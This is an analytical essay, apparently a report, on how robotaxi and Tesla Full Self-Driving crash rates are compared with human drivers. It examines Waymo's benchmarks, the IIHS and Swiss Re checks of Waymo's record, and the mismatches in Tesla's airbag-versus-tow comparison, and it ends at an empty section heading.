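The biggest step in the table converts crashes to crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts every crash one of its cars is in, whereas police statistics usually count a collision between two cars once. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same record as each driver, but looks twice as dangerous if the human rate is calculated as one crash per 200 miles. American police-reported crashes involve 1.78 vehicles on average, so this mistake makes a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look 78 percent worse. Scanlon and colleagues list five earlier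 publications that made it.

Robotaxi crash rates should be compared with human crash rates in the same place. After correction for unreported crashes, San Francisco's rate of injury crashes was 3.3 times the national rate, while the rate in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, was about the same as the nation's. Using a national average would therefore leave out most of the risk a robotaxi faces in San Francisco but would make little difference in Phoenix.

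Freeways have fewer crashes per mile, so leaving them out raised the human crash rate by 19 percent nationally and by 33 percent in San Francisco. Road type can account for most of an apparent safety advantage. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examined a claim that vehicles with more advanced automation crashed 43 percent less often than vehicles with simpler automation. The difference shrank to 10 percent after the analysis adjusted for how much of the driving was on freeways. Waymo's researchers have since calculated human crash rates for freeways too, in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues). Those rates will matter more as robotaxis use freeways.

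The method doesn't always favor Waymo, whose employees wrote the paper. Each step raised the human rate in San Francisco, which made Waymo look better, but the same method lowers the benchmark in Los Angeles, where the matched rate is 3.39, compared with 4.10 for surface streets nationally. The steps are also sensible in themselves, and the crash and mileage data are public, so a critic can redo the calculation.

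### Weighting by where the cars drive

A county average treats a mile downtown and a mile in a quiet suburb as equally risky. Robotaxis go where customers want rides, which tends to be the busier parts of a city. Chen and colleagues, also at Waymo, developed what they call a dynamic benchmark to deal with this. They divide a city into small areas, calculate the human crash rate in each, and weight those rates by where the robotaxis drive:

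benchmark = sum over all areas of (share of robotaxi miles in the area × human crash rate in the area)

Suppose human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles downtown. Their average is 3.5 crashes per million miles. If robotaxis drive 70 percent of their miles downtown, the human benchmark weighted to match is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2. A robotaxi fleet with 3 crashes per million miles would have 52 percent fewer crashes than the weighted benchmark, but only 14 percent fewer than the plain average.

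The effect on Waymo's published figures seems to be smaller. Its human benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, about 15 percent above the 5.82 in the earlier county-level paper. The increase is about 8 percent in Phoenix and 10 percent in Los Angeles. The weighting probably accounts for most of these increases.

The method can't adjust for time of day. Waymo says human crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the public mileage data are annual averages and can't be weighted by hour. The benchmark is therefore too low if robotaxis do an unusually large share of their driving at night, and too high if they do more of it in the daytime.

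Before making the comparison, Waymo also removes its own reported crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police databases don't count such vehicles either. This is fair to both sides, but it means the statistics leave out any car, whether driven by a person or software, that causes two others to collide without being hit itself.

### Choosing an outcome

The last step is to decide how bad a crash must be to count. Minor crashes give a clear result soonest, but they are also the ones that people report least. Scanlon and colleagues calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating a 75 percent reduction:

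| Outcome | Miles needed | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Any damage or injury | 0.5 million | Most human cases are missing from police records |
| Any reported injury | 5.7 million | The correction for missing cases is uncertain |
| Serious injury or death | 93 million | Few cases, and some are still missing |
| Death | 560 million | Very few cases |

For crashes with any injury, Waymo uses NHTSA's 32 percent correction. Without it, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82 percent to 74. Waymo's rate is much lower than the human rate either way. Waymo applies no correction to serious-injury crashes. If San Francisco's hospital records are a good guide, the serious-injury benchmark makes human drivers look safer than they are.

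Injury counts also depend on how many people are in the car. Jang found that 52 percent of the driverless cars in reported crashes had no passengers. Among fairly serious crashes, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars injured somebody, compared with 66 percent of those involving human drivers. For driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the difference. The comparison included only 80 crashes with passengers, and it covers how harmful crashes are, not how often they happen. Still, it supports the suspicion that empty miles lower Waymo's injury rate somewhat.

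Counting airbag deployments avoids several of these difficulties. A sensor triggers the airbag, so the count doesn't depend on whether anyone complained of pain. Waymo doesn't adjust the airbag figures for human drivers for underreporting, because nobody has estimated how many such crashes the police miss.

Towing is a less objective measure of crash severity. A person's car usually needs a tow because it won't drive, but a robotaxi company may tow a car that could still drive because a light knock has disturbed a sensor. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Counting any tow as a sign of severity made reversing crashes appear ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes involving driverless cars remained.

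### An agreed set of rules

In January 2024, researchers from companies, insurers and universities met in Washington to discuss comparisons like these. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024) then set out fifteen recommendations in *RAVE Checklist*. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, a study of crashes that have already happened on public roads. Its authors include employees of Waymo and Cruise, as well as researchers at IIHS, several universities and the insurer Swiss Re.

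The most important recommendation is to match the two sets of data on both crashes and miles. Researchers should also prefer outcomes they can observe directly, publish a table describing both groups of drivers, and explain their steps well enough for someone with the same data to repeat them. They should be careful about using minor crashes to draw conclusions about fatal ones, because the two often have different causes.

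When the best method is unclear, the checklist recommends that researchers either show how the result changes under different assumptions or choose the assumption that makes the automated cars look less safe, so that readers can treat the result as a minimum estimate of the cars' safety. It cites Kusano and colleagues' early Waymo study, which assumed that a crash had been reported by the police if the field for police investigation said "yes" or "unknown". The same study found that 48 percent of Waymo's crashes changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mile per hour, so a comparison that includes such light contacts depends heavily on how minor a contact the researcher counts as a crash.

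The checklist helps readers who can't redo the statistics, because missing information is easier to spot than a wrong calculation. A company fails on several points if it says how many times less often its cars crash than human drivers but doesn't define a crash, describe its benchmark or publish the miles its cars drove. But following the recommendations doesn't make a study correct, and researchers judge their own compliance. Waymo has published such an assessment of its own methods and says the checklist is on its way to becoming an international standard.

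### Which human driver?

Waymo says that comparing its cars with all human drivers in the same places, including drunk and tired ones, shows how its cars change the status quo. Researchers usually evaluate safety technology such as automatic braking this way, and the comparison is useful to a city that wants to know whether robotaxis could reduce its total number of crashes.

However, robotaxis don't replace average drivers. Many of their passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber, and some would have driven home drunk. The effect on a city's crashes depends on which trips robotaxis replace, and nobody has a good count of those. Waymo's comparison accurately estimates that effect only if the drivers it replaces have about the same crash rate as everyone else.

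Someone who never drinks and drives may want to compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers. No crash rate exists for that group, but a rough calculation can show how much the choice of benchmark might matter. Suppose impaired and inattentive drivers cover 10 percent of the miles and have 50 percent of the injury crashes. Everyone else would then have 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or 56 percent, of the average rate. That would lower Waymo's human benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.1 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's 0.67 would still be 68 percent lower. For the careful drivers to match Waymo, the impaired and inattentive drivers would have to account for about 84 percent of the crashes. The 10 and 50 percent figures are invented, but the calculation suggests that removing bad drivers from the benchmark would shrink Waymo's advantage without eliminating it.

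Professional drivers are the natural comparison for a taxi service. In 2023 Cruise adopted a benchmark based on a study of 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving by General Motors and two university institutes. The study had the advantage of recording crashes directly instead of relying on police reports. But General Motors owned Cruise, and Waymo says no public data on taxi or ride-hail drivers cover a wide range of outcomes. Professionals also aren't necessarily safer per mile, since they work long hours in busy places.

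Newer cars often have automatic braking and other aids that older cars lack, so comparing self-driving cars with newer human-driven cars helps separate the effect of the driver from that of some of the equipment. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, summarizes a study by Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86 and 90 percent fewer than people driving the newest cars.

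These figures imply that the newest cars had about 14 percent fewer property claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than the average. The stricter comparison made little difference to Waymo's percentages, although the ratio of the human injury claim rate to Waymo's fell from about 12 to 10. Both ratios are very imprecise because Waymo had only two injury claims.

The average driver is the best default comparison because it is the only one of these with good public data on both crashes and miles. A company that uses it should say so.

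### Comparing types of crash without mileage

Most robotaxi companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so none of these comparisons can include them. In late 2026, Jang compared the mix of crash types for automated cars with the mix for human drivers, rather than comparing how often they crash. This method needs only crash reports, so it can include any company that files them.

Jang used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, to read the companies' written accounts and sort the crashes into the categories used in NHTSA's national sample of police reports. Because that sample ends in 2024, Jang could compare only 828 automated-vehicle crashes with human ones. Jang then applied two filters separately to remove minor crashes. One kept crashes with a fairly serious injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, and the other kept crashes that a reasonable person would have reported.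 Jang counted a difference as a finding only if it appeared under both filters.

Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. The driverless share was 23 to 46 percent of the human share, depending on the filter. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 19 to 56 percent.

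The study also compared how often cars hit the vehicle in front with how often they were hit from behind. For human drivers as a group the ratio is 1, because every such collision involves one vehicle that hits and one that is hit. For driverless cars it was 0.12, meaning they hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. The confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.23, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

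This ratio comes closer than the others to measuring how well the software drives. It uses being hit from behind as a stand-in for mileage, assuming that all cars are about equally exposed to careless drivers behind them. A robotaxi that brakes abruptly would break that assumption, because it would be hit more often and its ratio would look better. To test for this, Jang checked whether the driverless cars were stationary when struck, and found that they were stationary slightly less often than human-driven cars. This is weak evidence against abrupt braking, since a car that has just braked hard may still be moving when the vehicle behind hits it.

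The model chose the right category in 74 percent of the cases Jang could check, and the companies' wording influenced the results. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way when given the company's account. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result. The finding about turns depends more heavily on the model's sorting, and a fleet could also have few turning crashes because its routes avoid difficult left turns.

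Even if every crash is classified correctly, the share of each crash type can't show whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over a certain distance, 20 of them involving a single vehicle, and a robotaxi fleet has 200 crashes over the same distance, also with 20 involving a single vehicle. Single-vehicle crashes make up 10% of the fleet's crashes, compared with 20% for human drivers, but the fleet has just as many of them and twice as many crashes overall.

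The method also covers fewer companies than it could in principle. Companies record an empty driver's seat differently. Waymo enters "none" for the driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. If only "none" counts as driverless, 455 of the 456 crashes are Waymo's. The broader definition adds 120 crashes, but Waymo still accounts for 79 percent of the total, and Cruise no longer runs robotaxis. The federal reports from 2021 to 2024 contain too few driverless crashes involving Zoox, Tesla and the newer services to compare even the types of crashes.

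## Waymo's crash record and the independent checks on it

Waymo reports that in 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo's own staff calculated both figures. IIHS and a team led by the reinsurer Swiss Re also found large reductions when they compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in other ways.

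### The counts behind the percentages

Waymo's headline claim of 841 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82 percent reduction, implies about 1,026 crashes for human drivers (841 ÷ 0.82) and 185 for Waymo. Waymo's data page also gives a crash rate and mileage for each city. Multiplying these and adding up the results gives 1,023 for human drivers and 182 for Waymo, which matches the headline apart from rounding.

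The same method gives about 58 serious crashes for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. Going by the city rates, two of Waymo's three were in San Francisco and one was in the Phoenix area. Two of the three are probably the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe.

Waymo's previous update covered data through March 2026. In *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, Alvarez (2026) reports 45 fewer serious-injury crashes, which implies 3 for Waymo and 48 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo announced 47 fewer, which also implies about 3 for Waymo. With 3 crashes against an expected 48, the true reduction could be between 82 and 99 percent. That range does not include uncertainty about the human benchmark.

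An earlier Waymo update, covering about 170 million miles, gave a reduction of 92 percent, which again implies about three crashes. The published reduction then rose to 94 and later 95 percent because Waymo kept driving and the count stayed at three. The rise may not reflect safer driving, since a fleet whose serious crash rate hadn't changed would have had about a one-in-six chance of adding no such crashes over the additional 100 million miles. The count could also still rise, because Waymo takes the severity of these crashes from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication.

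The injury figure is based on far more crashes and has changed less. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues first reported a reduction of 85 percent in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, based on about three crashes in 7.14 million miles. Jang cites the published paper for a reduction of 80 percent, which would correspond to four crashes, so one more crash would explain the difference.

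The same team's peer-reviewed follow-up, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. Waymo reported an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes in each of its last three updates. Subtracting the March totals from the June totals suggests that Waymo had about 27 injury crashes in the latest quarter, when human drivers would have had about 160. That reduction is similar to the one over earlier miles.

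### Which crashes Waymo avoids

Waymo's cars don't avoid all kinds of crashes equally well. These are the main types of injury crash over the 271.3 million miles:

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96 percent |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48 percent |
| Pedestrian hit | 93 | 7 | 93 percent |
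| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97 percent |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82 percent |
| Cyclist hit | 65 | 9 | 86 percent |
| Motorcyclist hit | 43 | 8 | 82 percent |

Intersections account for nearly half of the 841 crashes. Drivers there have to judge gaps and notice red lights, and a car that does both reliably avoids many collisions. Jang's comparison of crash types also found relatively few turning and single-vehicle crashes among driverless cars.

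Rear-end crashes make up almost half of the injury crashes Waymo still has. In most of them, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo from behind, since IIHS found that Waymo's car was the one hit in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. Software can brake more gently or leave more room, but it can't make the driver behind pay attention. Waymo may therefore find it hard to lower its injury rate much further while most of the cars around it have human drivers.

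### How IIHS checked the record

No Waymo employee co-wrote the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It began with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, filed by Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped those that happened off public roads or under manual control, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. This left 736 incidents.

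Three reviewers read the company's account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. At least two had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, together 22 percent of those reviewed.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these 159 crashes over 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent.

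The result depends heavily on judgement. The researchers cautiously counted every "maybe", and without those cases the reduction would have been 88 percent. They could also have been too quick to say "no", but Waymo would match the human rate only if they had been wrong about 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they excluded. The companies' reports mention police involvement in only 16 percent of the crashes judged "no". Jang, who had a language model apply a similar test, classed 27 percent of the crashes as reportable rather than 22 percent. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, the reduction would still be about 61 percent.

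IIHS found that Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, almost the same reduction as Waymo reports, although the two counted crashes quite differently. IIHS's rates per million miles were 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, while Waymo's page gives 0.67 and 3.77. IIHS left out many minor complaints of pain and did not adjust the human rate for unreported crashes. Including crashes with unknown injury severity for both Waymo and human drivers would lower the IIHS reduction to 75 percent.

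IIHS's data stop at the end of 2024, and Waymo has driven more than four-fifths of its miles since then. The published comparison for those miles is Waymo's own. Teoh and colleagues say reading every account by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow, and they want companies to report monthly mileage so researchers can update the comparison quickly.

### The disagreement over San Francisco

The IIHS results vary widely by city. Waymo had 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles and 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it had 3 or 4 percent more, depending on the rounding. The Austin figure means very little because Waymo had only two crashes there in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance.

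San Francisco is harder to explain, because Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there, its best result in any city. The figures differ partly because IIHS's 35 percent covers crashes of every severity, and the human total probably leaves out many crashes that caused only property damage. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS rates give a 76 percent reduction.

The rest of the gap comes from the human benchmark. Removing Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes makes its human rates comparable with the ones IIHS used, in injury crashes per million miles:

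| City | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's, without the adjustment | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two benchmarks are practically identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high as IIHS's. IIHS used the whole urbanized area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars at the time drove roughly within San Francisco County. Waymo's benchmark is probably the better match because it is weighted towards the districts where its cars drive most. The choice of benchmark matters a lot to Waymo's total, since San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of its miles and 59 percent of the 841 injury crashes it says it avoided.

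A harsh test uses the IIHS rates in all four cities and assumes that people report every injury crash. Human drivers would then have had about 373 injury crashes over Waymo's miles in those cities, instead of 968. Waymo had about 175, which would still be 53 percent fewer. The test is unfair to Waymo, whose count includes crashes in which someone complained of pain and went home, but it shows roughly how far the result could fall if Waymo's benchmark were badly wrong.

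### What the insurance claims add

Police records miss many crashes. Liability claims, which seek payment from the party held responsible, can reveal some of them because people who want compensation have a good reason to come forward. Swiss Re, which insures other insurance companies, led two studies of these claims. Waymo says the first study covered 3.8 million miles and found that its cars had 76 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers, and no injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims.

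Jang reports nine property claims and two injury claims in the larger study. Based on the percentages, human drivers would have had about 75 and 25. With only two injury claims, the true reduction in such claims could be anywhere from about 71 to 99 percent. Injury claims can also arrive long after a crash, so a study done soon afterwards may miss some.

The Swiss Re work was only partly independent of Waymo. Luigi Di Lillo of Swiss Re was the lead author, but four of the larger study's six authors (Gode, Scanlon, Chen and Victor) also wrote Waymo's early crash paper. The IIHS study's reference list gives Waymo as the publisher. Tilia Gode was Waymo's head of risk and insurance when the two companies became partners, according to Waymo's announcement (2022), in which a Swiss Re executive said the partnership would help make autonomous vehicles insurable. Both companies therefore had a business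 interest in the research. It is still useful evidence because insurance claims are a different kind of data from police reports and the result is in the same direction.

### Objections and replies

Waymo's staff wrote most of the papers, but the company says that journals have reviewed its methods and that anyone can download its crash list, its mileage and the data behind its benchmarks. Waymo also has to report its crashes to NHTSA, though IIHS had to rely on the company's own figures for how far the cars drove. Human drivers would have had 64 crashes in only about 16 million miles, so Waymo would have had to report triple its true mileage to hide an ordinary crash rate. That would be hard to do undetected in California, where regulators collect mileage themselves.

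IIHS paid for its own study, but it has some ties to Waymo. Teoh and Kidd wrote the RAVE checklist with several Waymo researchers, and Waymo's data page quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

An earlier outside study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), compared robotaxis in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers over about a million miles, while Cruise had a much higher one. The sample was small, but the study suggests that such comparisons don't automatically favor robotaxis.

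Waymo counts every crash its cars are in and publishes no breakdown by fault, which it calls a legal question. The IIHS results suggest that the lack of a breakdown doesn't hide bad driving, since the researchers thought Waymo's software was the main contributor to only 5 of the 64 crashes, and possibly to another 5.

By a rough calculation, human drivers are mainly to blame for about 2.3 crashes per million miles. This assumes that each crash has one driver who is mainly to blame and that the average crash involves 1.78 vehicles. Waymo's rate, counting all ten cases, would be 0.2, or 91 percent lower. However, the researchers judged blame from accounts that Waymo wrote.

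In the IIHS crashes, 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside. Of the crashes with empty Waymos, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of those with someone aboard. Empty cars could therefore lower the injury count, but Waymo replies that airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as injuries.

Based on the IIHS numbers, Waymo would have had about 38 percent more injury crashes if the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the occupied cars' did. Its total would rise from 182 to about 252, and the reduction would shrink from 82 to 75 percent. So empty cars probably improve Waymo's injury figure, but they explain only a small part of the reduction.

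**Waymo chooses where and when it drives.** Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. (The human figure would be somewhat higher if police always recorded the speed limit.) Comparing drivers within the same area doesn't fully correct for this difference, and the slower roads may be one reason Waymo's crashes are milder. Waymo's driving hours, however, seem to put it at a disadvantage in the comparison, as 41 percent of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent for human drivers.

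Waymo can also stop driving when the weather turns bad. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Waymo suspended service in Atlanta because of floods. Such pauses can't have made much difference to the IIHS result, because only 5 percent of the human crashes happened on wet roads. Removing all of them from the human total would lower the reduction from 68 to 67 percent. The cities in Waymo's figures get hardly any snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in it.

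**Waymo has driven enough miles for a sound comparison of injury crashes, but not yet of deaths.** Its 271 million miles are a tiny fraction of the trillions Americans drive each year, but the uncertainty in a comparison comes almost entirely from the smaller group, and Waymo's 182 injury crashes are plenty. Waymo illustrates this with a school district where 30 percent of students fail a test. If only one student fails in a class of 20, that class did better than chance would explain, whether the district has a thousand students or a hundred thousand.

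### Crashes per mile and crashes per trip

In January 2026, six months before the IIHS study came out, Zipper argued that nobody yet knew whether robotaxis were safer. The study weakens his argument about crashes in general, but it doesn't resolve the uncertainty about deaths or fully answer his question about equivalent trips.

IIHS and Waymo both count crashes per mile, but a passenger's trip also requires the empty miles the car drives to reach the pickup. If about half of Waymo's miles are empty, as California's data suggest, its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles become about 1.34 per million miles with a passenger. That is 64 percent below the 3.77 for human drivers, so Waymo still does much better than a person driving their own car. The gap would be wider for a human-driven taxi or Uber, because those also drive empty miles.

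This estimate still compares Waymo with average human drivers, and it can't match trips by hour, route or type of driver. Zipper is right that nobody has properly compared matched trips. But human drivers on equivalent trips would have to be nearly three times as safe as average to erase the difference.

Waymo says it would have to increase total driving by more than 80 percent before its service caused a net increase in a city's crashes. That figure doesn't distinguish rides that replace car trips from rides that replace walking or taking a train. For rides that replace car trips, it understates Waymo's advantage, because at its current injury rate the company could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced and still reduce injuries. Rides that replace walking or train trips add driving, and therefore some crash risk.

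### Freeways, new cities and what insurers still need

The IIHS study leaves out freeways, as Waymo's own comparison does. Teoh also limited the claim by location, telling Claims Journal that Waymo's cars have "lower crash rates than humans in the areas they operate".

Atlanta is the best evidence so far that the results carry over to a new city. Waymo's March 2026 update, the first to include Atlanta, reported 86 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 5.4 million miles there. By June, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in the city and the reduction was 87 percent. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher who has studied human ride-hail drivers, said in Waymo's March update that the consistency across locations supported the conclusions. But five cities are a small sample, and Waymo decides where to open.

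Insurers have reason to want more claims data, because they have to set a price when Waymo enters a city, before it has had any crashes there. Gode pointed out in 2022 that safer cars would also leave insurers with fewer claims for their models, and eleven claims in 25 million miles is very little data.

Jang's study of insurance pricing estimated how much weight an insurer should give a city's own crash record against the average for all the cities. It used 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. Even with that much data, the study gave a city's own record a weight of only 12 to 46 percent. For a city with no record, an insurer has to rely entirely on data from other cities, preferably ones with similar streets and traffic. Jang calculated that it would take data from about twelve cities to tell whether matching cities by similarity improves the predictions.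 Waymo operates in more than twelve cities but publishes results for five.

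## Tesla's claims for Full Self-Driving and its robotaxis

Tesla publishes totals for Full Self-Driving (FSD) and a description of its method. These show where "seven times safer" and "ten times safer" come from and why both are too high, but they don't include enough information to calculate the right figure.

### How Tesla gets to seven and ten

Tesla records a "major collision" when a car's airbags or another single-use safety device goes off while FSD is on, or within five seconds of the driver switching it off. It divides the miles driven on FSD by the number of these collisions. For the average American vehicle, Tesla divides total miles driven nationwide by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow.

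FSD figure = miles on FSD ÷ Tesla crashes that set off an airbag or similar device

average figure = miles driven by all US vehicles ÷ vehicles in crashes that ended with a tow

Dividing the first figure by the second gives the multiple that Tesla advertises.

The "ten times" claim dates from when Tesla combined the crash figures for FSD and Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance software. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* gives one crash per 6.36 million miles for the third quarter of 2025, about nine times the distance Tesla gives for the average vehicle. Autopilot is meant for highways, where crashes are rarer, so including it raised the average distance between crashes. Tesla removed Autopilot from the figures in November 2025, and the claim fell from ten times to seven.

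The multiple has since grown again. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles as of February 2026. Motorhead reports that by November Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

| Figures | Miles per major collision | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
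| Third quarter of 2025, Autopilot and FSD | 6.36 million | 699,000 for the average US vehicle | 9.1 |
| November 2025, FSD only | 5.1 million | 699,000 for the average US vehicle | 7.3 |
| February 2026, FSD only | 5.3 million | 660,000 for the average US vehicle | 8.0 |
| February 2026, FSD only | 5.3 million | 2.18 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features | 2.4 |

More than half of the rise from 7.3 to 8.0 came from the new figure for the average vehicle, not from FSD.

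### Airbags against tow trucks

If a driver clips a parked car and bends a wheel, the car may need a tow even if no airbag goes off. That crash counts in Tesla's figure for the average vehicle, but the same crash in a Tesla on FSD wouldn't count as a major collision. The federal figure also includes every vehicle in the crash, even one driven away with only a scratched bumper.

Tesla defends its choice by saying the other federal sources fit worse. One covers all police-reported crashes, about 72 percent of which only damage property, and another covers only fatal crashes. But the towed-crash data also record whether airbags deployed, so Tesla could have counted the same kind of crash in both its own figures and the federal ones.

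Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, made that comparison for Reuters in May 2026. When he compared airbag crashes on both sides, Tesla's tenfold advantage fell to about threefold. Two other traffic-safety researchers checked the calculation and agreed. Benedetti used Tesla's older figures, which included Autopilot, but Tesla has kept the same mismatch since. A similar correction would reduce the claimed sevenfold advantage to a little over twofold.

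Benedetti warned that even the corrected result doesn't mean FSD is three times safer than the average driver, because other flaws remain. The result also implies that the average vehicle went roughly 2 million miles between airbag crashes, a third of the 6.36 million miles for Teslas on Autopilot or FSD. That is about the same as the 2.18 million miles Tesla gives for people driving modern Teslas themselves, which is odd because new cars with automatic braking ought to do better than the average vehicle. Part of the explanation may be that newer cars have more airbags to set off and that Tesla also counts crashes that set off other devices, so matching on airbags could be slightly unfair to Tesla.

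Tesla's claim of "7x fewer minor collisions" has even weaker support. Without a federal count of comparable minor collisions, Tesla estimated one by multiplying the federal figure for towed crashes by the ratio of minor to major collisions among manually driven Teslas. The mismatch between airbag deployments and towed crashes therefore affects this claim too.

### New cars, short windows and lost signals

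The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, according to S&P Global Mobility figures cited by Reuters. This difference favors FSD in comparisons with the average vehicle, since most new cars of any brand have automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring. In Tesla's own data for busy urban streets, FSD had 50 percent fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, and 74 percent fewer than old Teslas without them. These figures imply that, with a person driving both, the newer cars had 48 percent fewer major collisions than the old ones. Some of that gap may come from differences between the owners rather than the equipment.

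The five-second window also favors FSD. If FSD steers into a bad position and the driver takes over, brakes and skids for six seconds before hitting something, Tesla doesn't count the crash against FSD. Koopman points out that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to deal with an unexpected danger. Tesla could show how much the choice of window matters by publishing the count under both its own window and NHTSA's 30-second one.

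Some crashes never reach Tesla's database because the car has no phone signal or the impact destroys its transmitter. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data. Police still record such crashes, so their absence from Tesla's data makes FSD look better compared with the national figure. The effect on the total is probably modest. If Tesla missed a tenth of its major collisions, 7.3 would fall to 6.6, though the missing tenth could include many of the deaths.

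A person also supervises FSD the whole time, so the data compare people who have FSD with people who mostly don't. That comparison is reasonable for judging whether a customer should buy the software, but it provides very little evidence about how the car would drive alone.

A few of Tesla's choices make the average driver look somewhat safer. Its sensors record a crash whether or not anyone calls the police, while the federal figure covers only police-reported crashes. The national mileage also includes trucks and motorcycles, but the crash count leaves out any crash in which no passenger vehicle needed a tow. These choices are unlikely to offset the ones that favor Tesla, since people usually report a crash that leaves a car undrivable.

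### Why seven is more than either of its parts

Tesla also publishes separate results for highways and other roads. On highways, FSD went 8.9 million miles between major collisions, compared with 1.5 million for the average vehicle, a ratio of 5.9. Tesla claims a ratio of about five on other roads, yet its ratio for all roads together is seven, higher than either of the separate ratios.

The combined ratio can exceed both the highway and non-highway ratios only if the two groups split their miles differently between those roads. In 2025, 63 percent of FSD miles in North America were on highways, compared with 46 percent for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. By Tesla's figures, the average vehicle has about three times as many major collisions per mile off the highway as on it. FSD's larger share of highway miles would therefore lower its overall collision rate even if the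 software had no effect on safety. This makes the headline ratio of seven too high by Tesla's own figures, even before correcting for airbags or age.

The separate results for highways and other roads are also weaker than they look, because Tesla had no comparable national figures for each. It split the national crash rate in the same proportions as the crashes in its own manually driven fleet. Tesla defends this method by arguing that its fleet is large and present in every state. But if Tesla owners' crashes divide differently from everyone else's, the method will overstate the average driver's crash rate on one kind of road and understate it on the other, and it is unknown which rate is overstated.

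Koopman found a discrepancy in Tesla's crash figures. Tesla offers its pre-2014 cars as a stand-in for the average American vehicle because they are about as old and lack modern safety features. Off the highway, those cars averaged 776,000 miles between major collisions, while Tesla's estimate for the average vehicle is 505,000. Either their owners drive more safely or in safer places than most Americans, or Tesla's estimate overstates how often ordinary drivers have major collisions.

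### The comparison with other Teslas

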